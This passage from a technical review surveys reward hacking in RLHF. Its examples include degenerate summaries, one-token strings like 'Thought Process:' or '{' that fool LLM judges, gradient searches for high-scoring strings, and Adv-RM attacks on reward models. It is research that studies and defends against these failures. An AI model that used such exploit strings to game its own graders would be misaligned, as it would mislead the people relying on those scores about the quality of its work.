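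Stiennon and colleagues published eight samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats. One, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the same misspelling of "thought", an insult and a "pls". The researchers call the samples long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still give the rough gist of the post. Even the gist is sometimes doubtful, as when a girlfriend who covers her tracks online in one human summary is snooping through personal things in the policy's version.

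These summaries are better described as exaggerated than incoherent, because a reader can tell what they are about and the reward model probably explains some of their oddities. Many posts in the dataset ask for advice, so their summaries often end with a question. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question doesn't belong, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time. Ending every summary with a plea for help takes that bias to an extreme. The misspellings have no similarly obvious explanation.

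The exaggeration still moved the policy very far from where it started. Over 48 tokens, 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, so each token was on average (a geometric mean) about 180 times more likely than under the initial policy. No feasible best-of-n search would find this style, and RL almost certainly reached it in small steps. By the definitions used here, the samples are off-distribution and don't look natural, though they are far from random tokens.

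### Near-empty answers that a judge accepted

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more abrupt collapse. The reward came from a judge, a language model that read a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then answered YES or NO to whether the response matched the reference. A YES earned one point and a NO earned none. The policy was the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Training used 30,000 questions, with four responses to each.

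During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The trained policy was then tested on 5,000 new questions. It replied only "Thought Process:" to 94% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings on a range of judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks, the two openers above, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used about 18,000 questions from two general reasoning sets and three maths sets (GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AIME, an olympiad-level competition). None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

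| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst single case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% (blank space, AIME) |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% (blank space, AIME) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% ("Thought process:", GSM8K) |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% ("Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K) |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% ("Thought process:", general questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% ("Solution", MATH) |
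| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% (blank space, MATH) |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% ("Thought process:", AIME) |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% ("Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K) |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% (blank space, general questions) |

The worst case matters more than the average, because a single string that works is enough for a policy to exploit the reward model. General-Verifier, a model built specifically to check answers, looks fairly safe on average but accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 87% of AIME problems.

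These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and at least one newer judge does much better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 similar strings on seven open judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges accept a blank space, even with the correct answer in front of them, because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On one of the general reasoning sets it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best partial. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over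 five verdicts did not reliably lower the rate. On GSM8K it raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the problem by training judges on counterexamples. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, typically "To solve the problem, we need to find…" or similar. They labeled all of these NO and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Most of that improvement probably came from the original data, though, because Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and was trained only on the 160,000 original examples, had already brought the rate down from 12.6% to 1.1%. The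 rates were also measured on a fixed set of strings, and a policy trained against the repaired judge could find others that fool it.

### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran into the same problem while trying to improve maths training. The programs that checked answers by fixed rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, usually because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected, and trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the combined reward. When an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model did the rechecking, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, against 55.0% with the rules alone, and the researchers saw no sign of exploitation.

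They then fine-tuned that small model to be a better verifier. Among the difficult answers that the program had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often right. But it worked worse as a reward. The policy learned to exploit it, and the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. To detect the exploitation, the researchers compared the training reward with GPT-4o's grades of the same responses, which stood in for gold reward. According to Lyu and colleagues, policies trained against such verifiers can learn to output strings like a single "{" instead of solving the problem.

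Lyu and colleagues later measured both verifiers on these strings, which shows why the more accurate one failed.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on a policy's ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Accepts "{" | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |

An accuracy test uses ordinary answers, with almost no lone braces, so it can't reveal this weakness. When Lyu and colleagues trained policies on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original verifier in one of three.

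Huang and colleagues found that verifiers which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with empty characters and garbled text, whether or not they had been fine-tuned for the task. Verifiers that give a verdict directly were much more robust, and a policy trained against one of them did not exploit it. But giving a direct verdict isn't enough to protect a verifier, because the Llama judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also answered with only YES or NO and were the easiest to fool.

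### Why the policies left ordinary answers

In the summarization experiment the cause was a weak KL penalty, since the researchers weakened it on purpose. The penalty also did little to prevent the collapse into "Thought Process:", because the exploit was so short. Before any special fine-tuning, 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy that Lyu and colleagues used were degenerate strings of this sort, or about one in 9,200. A policy that always gave such a response would be only about 9 nats from where it began, compared with 250 for the summaries. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.01, at which 9 nats cost 0.09 points, while an accepted response earned a full point. (They also normalized the rewards, so the true exchange rate was somewhat different.)

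Under a weak penalty, the exploit can still raise the total reward, but this doesn't explain why the policy learned it instead of solving the problems. On a question that the initial policy often gets right, a correct answer gets at least as much reward as the exploit and starts out far more probable, so the optimal policy under the penalty would favour correct answers. The policy probably learned the exploit because the same two words get a reward on nearly every question, so each update pushes the policy in the same direction, whereas learning to solve one problem helps only a little with the next.

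Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test of what makes a policy find an exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and no KL penalty at all, drawing 256 responses per step. Without further intervention, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps, so the absence of a penalty was not enough. For the main runs, they then fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers with about a quarter of them replaced by degenerate strings, so that it sampled each string at a rate they could control. For each string they calculated what they call exposure:

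exposure = responses per step × probability that the policy writes the string × probability that the judge accepts it

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy always exploited the string with the highest exposure first. The string that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs. No string with an exposure below 1.92 became common in any of the main runs. At the natural rate of one in 9,200, exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every string.

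In a separate test with only two planted strings, which made up 3% of the fine-tuning examples, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time. But the policy wrote the brace several times as often and exploited it first. A string with a higher acceptance rate could still take over later. Once one exploit fills most of the responses, only something the judge accepts even more often can beat the average.

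These results make the collapses in the two earlier experiments somewhat surprising, since nobody had planted any strings there. Both experiments used base models, which have had no training as chat assistants and may be more likely to stop after an opening phrase. Both policies were also larger than Lyu and colleagues' policy. Counting near-empty responses from the base model before training would test the first explanation.

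A lucky brace changes the policy much more on a hard problem than on an easy one, because GRPO compares responses within a group. In a group of eight, an accepted response gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q), where q is the fraction that the judge accepts. This is about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but only 0.54 if six are accepted. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on problems that the initial policy solved once or twice in eight attempts.

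Long training can give an exploit time to develop. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on training without reference answers, based the reward on an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. This is evidence about the effect of long training, not about incoherence, because a wrong solution that the evaluator approves may still read well.

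Exploits that the initial policy already samples can also be long. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a teacher model scores a student's responses, and ranks those responses by score before training begins. Those in the top tenth were almost never correct, and they were the longest and most repetitive. They were rare at first, but training made them more common until it collapsed. Training from a different starting model did not collapse. Any reader can see that repetitive loops and near-empty answers are bad, but an initial policy can produce both, so a penalty for moving away from that policy filters them out poorly.

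A policy can collapse to very short output without having fooled its evaluator. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the policy became almost completely deterministic within 30 steps and its responses shrank to about four tokens. The task was so hard that almost no response succeeded, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from and settled on a short, fixed output. Unlike the equally empty responses of Zhao and colleagues' policy, these earned almost no reward.

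## Searching token by token for high-scoring strings

The policies that learned to write "Thought Process:" and misspelled summaries exploited errors they could reach, and the same evaluators may have had worse errors on other inputs. Researchers can look for these errors by searching a reward model's inputs without a policy. Kwa and colleagues searched Starling 7B-alpha this way to test whether the heavy-tailed errors in their theorem about the KL penalty occur in a real reward model.

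### Why heavy tails defeat the penalty

The theorem depends on how quickly high scores become rare. Let F(t) be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score above t. The scores are heavy-tailed if F(t) shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose a new policy devotes a share 1/t of its output to responses that score above t, and otherwise behaves like the initial policy. Its average reward rises by about one point or slightly more, because a fraction 1/t of its output has gained at least about t points. The initial policy already spends a fraction F(t) of its output there, so the KL divergence is roughly (1/t) · log((1/t) / F(t)). For three illustrative tails, the cost in nats is:

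| Threshold t | Share of output | Power law, F = t⁻³ | Exponential, F = e⁻ᵗ | Normal, variance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

Under the power law, one response in a billion scores above 1,000. The new policy makes such responses a million times more common, so they make up a thousandth of its output. Because log(1,000,000) is only 13.8, they add only about 0.014 to the KL divergence. With a higher threshold t, the policy can achieve any gain in average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence. Under the normal distribution, the same strategy requires more KL divergence as t increases.

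A second theorem shows that if gold reward has a light tail, any gain in average gold reward shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. The policy's extra proxy reward is then almost all error. A third theorem extends the argument to text. A language model writes by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over finished texts, some policy produces it. None of the three theorems requires the error to be independent of quality.

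Strictly speaking, no reward model has a heavy tail, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length, so their scores have a maximum. The practical question is whether the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range an optimizer can reach.

The theorems prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They expect more trouble when developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. To demonstrate that case, they trained the small language model Pythia 1B with PPO and a KL target of 0.5. A reward model's score served as the gold reward, and the proxy reward added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the response used the word "the". Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later its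 completions were full of them, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers designed the error to be exploitable, so the run shows that PPO can find this kind of exploit but doesn't measure how often real reward models have one.

Putting an upper limit on the reward would have prevented this. A limit has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, because clipped rewards can give a trading agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Another option is to replace the KL penalty. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that preceded the paper, cites a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities rather than its logarithm. If proxy and gold reward are sufficiently correlated under the initial policy, a limit on chi-squared divergence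 also limits the gap between the two rewards. In the power-law example, the chi-squared divergence is about 10, 100 and 1,000 at the three thresholds, so the penalty for the strategy no longer shrinks from one threshold to the next. But this penalty also stops the policy from learning good behaviour that the initial policy almost never shows.

### A gradient search on Starling

Kwa and colleagues first used sampling to test whether real reward models have heavy tails. They had Llama 2-chat continue from five random tokens 16,000 times and scored the results with Starling 7B-alpha. They also scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with Starling and with a smaller OpenAssistant reward model. But sampling can't reach far into a tail. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16,000 lies only about four standard deviations above the mean. A sample of that size would also almost certainly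 miss a string that turns up once in a billion draws.

Kwa and colleagues used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), a faster version of an algorithm that other researchers had developed to find text that makes chat models ignore their safety training. ACG starts from a string and computes the gradient of the score at every position, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would change the score. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. So the algorithm uses the estimate only to shortlist replacements, then scores the edited strings in full, keeps the best and repeats. ACG is faster largely because it changes several positions at once early in the search and fewer later. Kwa and colleagues searched strings of 133 tokens for 1,000 rounds, with three candidate replacements per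 position, which took about eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

The best string scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of −1339.70 under Llama 2-chat. That is about −10 per token, close to the log-probability of picking each token uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary of 32,000.

The researchers then calculated what a policy would gain by writing this string 1% of the time and behaving like Llama 2-chat otherwise. When a policy gives a share α of its output to a string that the initial policy writes with a much smaller probability q, the KL divergence is about α · log(α/q). Here that is

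0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats

and the gain in average reward is

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257

The paper puts a minus sign in front of 1339.70, which would make the divergence negative. It also gives the second sum as 2.2377 − 0.3329, which would make the gain 0.019 instead of the stated 0.0257. The stated figure fits only if the chat model's average reward was −0.3329. Neither error affects the conclusion, because the gain is tiny either way.

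By the best-of-n formula, keeping the best of about 1.7 million samples gives a divergence of 13.35 nats. If the chat model's scores are normally distributed, as they roughly appeared to be, the best sample would score about five standard deviations above the average. Even if the standard deviation were only 0.1, the gain would be 0.5, about 20 times the gain from the string. To match best-of-n at this divergence, a string that makes up 1% of the output would have to score about 500 standard deviations above the average.

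So a fairly strong search of this reward model found no string whose reward would outweigh the KL penalty. But it covered only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^600 strings of 133 tokens, and a search that follows gradients can get stuck on a string that no small edit improves. Zhang and colleagues reached far higher scores with a different attack in 2026. The search also maximized reward alone, without favouring more probable strings. A penalized policy trades reward against improbability, so a string with the same score and a log-probability of −50 would be a much better exploit than the one ACG found.

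### Light tails without independence

The reassuring theorem requires error that is both light-tailed and independent of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with made-up distributions and independent error, for n up to 65,536. With normally distributed error, gold reward rose steadily with n. With heavy-tailed error, drawn from a lognormal or Student's t-distribution, gold reward usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined.

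Independence is hard to defend for reward models. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different domains. An expert may judge ordinary proposals well but be fooled by one containing extremely clever manipulation, and the resulting error would not look like random noise.

Kwa and colleagues show that a seemingly mild replacement for the assumption isn't enough. In their example, gold reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for responses whose gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and every other response has no error. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every level of gold reward. But very high proxy rewards come far more often from error in these middling responses than from high gold reward, so selecting hard for proxy reward picks out middling responses.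 The paper gives their average gold reward in the limit as zero, but it should be 1, the top of the middling range, because responses with higher gold reward need less error to reach the same score. The conclusion still holds. With independent error of the same variance, gold reward would keep rising by a fifth of a point for every point of proxy reward, so in this example removing the error from the best responses makes the outcome of optimization worse.

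Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases in which error and quality are dependent. In the first, gold reward and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold m, average gold reward is then about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The paper assumes that gold reward varies more than the error does (a > b), which guarantees that optimizing proxy reward raises gold reward, whatever the covariance c. Without that assumption, optimization can lower gold reward. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers gold reward by a quarter of a point.

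In their second case, the error follows a power law and large errors tend to occur where gold reward is low, so selecting for proxy reward drives gold reward down to its minimum. This is worse than any outcome in Kwa and colleagues' theorems about independent error, where the worst result of selection is the initial policy's average gold reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law "weak" when selection is useless and "strong" when it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the error determines which occurs.

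Dependence could also explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall although the open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may activate features in the reward model that people actively dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed error and the open ones don't. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall, which the jointly normal case can't explain by itself because its gold reward only rises or only falls. The relation between error and quality must therefore have changed during optimization.

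### Scoring every one-token answer

A search can cover every possible response when responses are limited to a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its own vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies include word fragments, code, emoji and many languages, with about 256,000 tokens for the four models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for the six built on Meta's Llama 3 series. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine of the ten came from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard.

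The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data but started from different base models. Their scores are on different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | "LOVE" (4.6), "felicity" (4.5), "love" (4.3) | "freedom" (3.4), "Freedom" (3.3), "LOVE" (3.3) |
| Lowest | words for rape and a racial slur (−9.6) | ".assertFalse" (−11.4), "homosexuals" (−11.3), "jihadists" (−11.1) |

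The highest-scoring tokens of both models are sensible answers, and the search covered every token, so no nonsense token scores higher. The Llama-based model ranked code fragments near the bottom, so for single tokens it extrapolated in the safe direction. In most of the ten models, common words also scored higher than rare ones. This bias would steer a policy towards ordinary vocabulary and away from gibberish, though it may also make its writing blander.

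The low scores of words for groups of people are a different kind of error. Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to penalize these words because the words appear disproportionately in the unsafe, rejected responses in the training data. A policy could exploit this without writing anything odd, by not mentioning the groups.

The researchers compared the models with people by having the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had already ranked by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Leaving out ties, two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model and the visitors did so about 65% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first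 and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample of humanity, so who uses the site may explain part of the gap between them and the models, but it can't explain why the models differ from one another.

Some of the disagreement comes from the base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training. The difference also persisted when the researchers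 trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. The base model is therefore a source of error separate from the labelers and the preference data.

In the same work, nonsense tokens did become a problem for another kind of reward, the difference between two language models' log-probabilities for a response. This difference can serve as a reward because RL with it and a KL penalty would turn the first model into the second. When the researchers computed it for single tokens, the raw differences could be very large for junk that neither model would ever write. For example, if one model gives a token a probability of e^(−20) and the other e^(−30), the difference is 10 nats. The ranking of tokens became usable only after they weighted each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. "Freedom" then came first in the comparison of a small Llama model with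 a small Gemma model, and "Love" came second to last.

Testing single tokens misses exploits that depend on combinations, so Christian and colleagues also ran a gradient search, similar to the one on Starling, for longer answers that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model scores highly. With three tokens, the search found "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which many chat interfaces display as bold type. This scored 9.0, compared with 4.6 for the bare word. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means the bold version should win about 99% of comparisons. An ordinary policy could easily learn to use bold type, so this exploit is natural-looking even though the search wasn't limited to natural text.

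Strings of about twenty tokens were less grammatical. For "What is the best thing ever?", one search started from a row of x's and produced a string that scored 9.7 and ended "authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, a string that ended "This famous response WINS!" scored 7.5. Strings of code fragments again got the lowest scores, down to −17. The high-scoring strings are broken English, but unlike random tokens, they stay close to the question and its expected tone. They come from a few searches on one small model, and their scores would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a well-written answer to the same question. If such an answer scored 12, the strings would be garbled versions of a higher-scoring answer, and training a policy on the reward would not favor them over it.

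## A policy trained to find a reward model's errors

The token searches maximized only the score, so the researchers had to read the results to tell exploits from good answers. An optimizer that looks for exploits directly also needs a signal that a response is bad. Adv-RM, a method from Bukharin and colleagues, gets that signal from a comparison reward model. It uses RL to train a policy to write responses that the reward model under attack (the target) scores above average and the comparison model scores very low.

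### Rewarding disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding the policy for any gap between the two scores, as long as the target's score stayed above a threshold. But two reward models can also disagree about a good answer, when one scores it high and the other even higher. They therefore used a lopsided reward. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the comparison model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let T be the target's average score for the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. The attacking policy receives

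R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

where λ is between 8 and 12 and C is a penalty of 25. (The paper lists C as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the sign is presumably a slip.) An invented example with λ = 10 and T = 0 shows which responses this favours. The last two columns change one part of the reward at a time.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward | If λ = 1 | If there is no threshold |
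| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Decent answer that the target overrates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad answer that the target scores as ordinary | 0.5 | −3 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Garbage | −3 | −3.5 | −28 | −28 | 32 |

The attacker gets the highest reward for the bad answer, although the target scores it only slightly above average. With equal weights, the decent answer would get almost as much reward as the bad one, and without the threshold, the garbage would get the most.

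The attacking policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. It wrote four responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm, RLOO, compared each response's reward with the average of the other three. The objective had no KL penalty.

### Comparison with ordinary overoptimization

Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy in the usual way, on the target's score, to see what the special reward added. They trained it for three times as many steps as gave the best performance (150 instead of 50 in their synthetic setting).

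The synthetic setting follows Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model as the gold standard, in this case Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron. The researchers relabeled a preference dataset with it and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, using different random seeds to order the data. One served as the target and the other as the comparison model. They counted successful attacks in two ways:

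- By the standard criterion, the target scores the attacking response above an alternative response, while the gold model scores it below.
- By the strict criterion, the target scores the response above the initial policy's average, while the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

They added the strict criterion because two similar responses can meet the standard criterion by chance. They describe its cut-off as the bottom 5% of the initial policy's responses, but in a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%. The table also includes TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms.

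| Attack | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, test prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary overoptimization | 8.31% | 2.85% | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| TextFooler | 9.57% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.31% | 92.91% | 100% | 100% |

Adv-RM's results were partly due to selection, since the researchers generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement. Without this filtering, its strict success rate on training prompts was 73%, still far above the other methods' rates.

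The extra training may have done harm despite the low figures for ordinary overoptimization. A policy can be well past its best point and still write better answers than it did at the start, and such answers meet neither criterion. Bukharin and colleagues remark that the overoptimized policy often wrote high-quality responses with "only minor quirks (e.g., excessive formatting)", which were not necessarily worse than the initial policy's.

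They then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. For these models they used only the standard criterion, and human annotators or a language model decided which response was worse. Four annotators compared 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them. They trained the ordinary policy for 240 steps, again three times the best number.

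| Target | Overoptimization, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures have standard errors of about five or six points, so the differences between the two Nemotron models mean little. The gap between the two methods, however, is far larger than the standard errors.

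### The exploits it found

Each target had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 rewarded responses without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork-Gemma transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. The errors seem to come from the individual reward models rather than from the human preferences behind them, because a flaw that labelers approved of would probably have appeared in more than one model.

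An attentive reader would notice all of these exploits, even though a reply without punctuation is intelligible and the long texts contain ordinary prose around the nonsense. Llama 405B, used as a judge, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while human annotators confirmed 83%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted a language model's confirmation only if the model preferred the same response in both orders of presentation. But DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% under the same rule. Llama 405B may have overlooked the nonsense, in which case a developer who used it to check for reward hacking would have missed most of these exploits.

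### Disagreement as a detector

If two reward models disagree sharply about exploits, a developer might use their disagreement as a warning during ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues tested this idea in the synthetic setting by correlating the disagreement between their two small models with gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 among the initial policy's responses and −0.70 among Adv-RM's. Squaring these figures shows that disagreement accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in gold reward among ordinary responses and 49% among adversarial ones.

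The two reward models had learned from the same data, so on familiar responses they probably differed by little more than noise. On the adversarial responses, the target's scores were similar to those it gave ordinary responses, so most of the variation in disagreement must have come from the comparison model. The −0.70 therefore largely reflects the comparison model giving the worst responses the lowest scores. The attacker had also been searching for responses that the comparison model scored low. An exploit that arose in ordinary training might not show this pattern.

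Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high disagreement is a useful sign of a bad response, but that subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout training may just add noise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites supporting evidence on ordinary responses from a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

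Afrin and Shihab also explain why no amount of disagreement data can reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose J reward models score a response, and model j's error is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all of them and uⱼ is its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores around their mean. The shared error c doesn't appear in the second formula. With five models and both variances equal to 1, the average score's error has a variance of 1.2 and disagreement averages 0.8. If the shared variance were 10 instead, the error variance would be 10.2, but disagreement would still average 0.8. More generally, one could raise a response's true quality by any amount and lower every model's error by the same amount, and all the scores would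 stay as they were. To find a shared error, a developer needs some outside measure of quality.

Adding reward models has limited value for the same reason. Afrin and Shihab prove that when errors have light tails, the response chosen by best-of-n has an average score no more than √(2v · log n) above its true quality, where v is a bound on the variance of the average score's error. This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to the prompt, since it doesn't affect the choice. If the models' shared error and each model's independent error are normally distributed with variance 1, and n = 64, the limit is 4.1 points with one reward model and 3.2 with five, and adding more models can't bring it below 2.9.

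Experiments with ensembles fit this account. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models almost always worked better than using one. With PPO, taking the models' lowest score or subtracting a penalty for their disagreement reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. Even the separately pretrained ensembles left some exploits in place, because every member made similar errors.

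Adv-RM may also miss responses that all the reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the comparison model also gave a high score to a proof with one well-hidden false step, the attacker would lose reward for writing it.

### Retraining on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues used the attacks to repair reward models. They kept only responses that the target scored above average and whose disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the usual level for the initial policy. They paired each one with an ordinary response that also scored above average, and labeled the ordinary response as preferred. After adding about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, they trained a new reward model from scratch. They attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

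The procedure needs no human labels, but its automatic labels can be wrong. For the two Nemotron models, annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks.

The researchers tested the repair on 8-billion-parameter reward models, not on the large ones they had attacked. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. Their best quality in the synthetic setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The repair raised the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench from 83.3% to 84.0%.

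Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the pairs were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them. Adversarial training also tripled compute, from 224 to 672 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Conventional training takes 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round adds 224 hours because it trains an attacking policy and then a new reward model.

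A repaired model that resists Adv-RM may still be open to other attacks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test against standard attacks, and they measure how well training against one attack protects against others. They edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps and counted an attack as successful if the edited response outscored the preferred one. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on token swaps chosen by gradient reduced the success rate of that attack from 95% to 68%. But the success rate of an attack that replaced words with plausible alternatives fell only from 99% to 97%. Combining four kinds of adversarial training did no better against this second attack.

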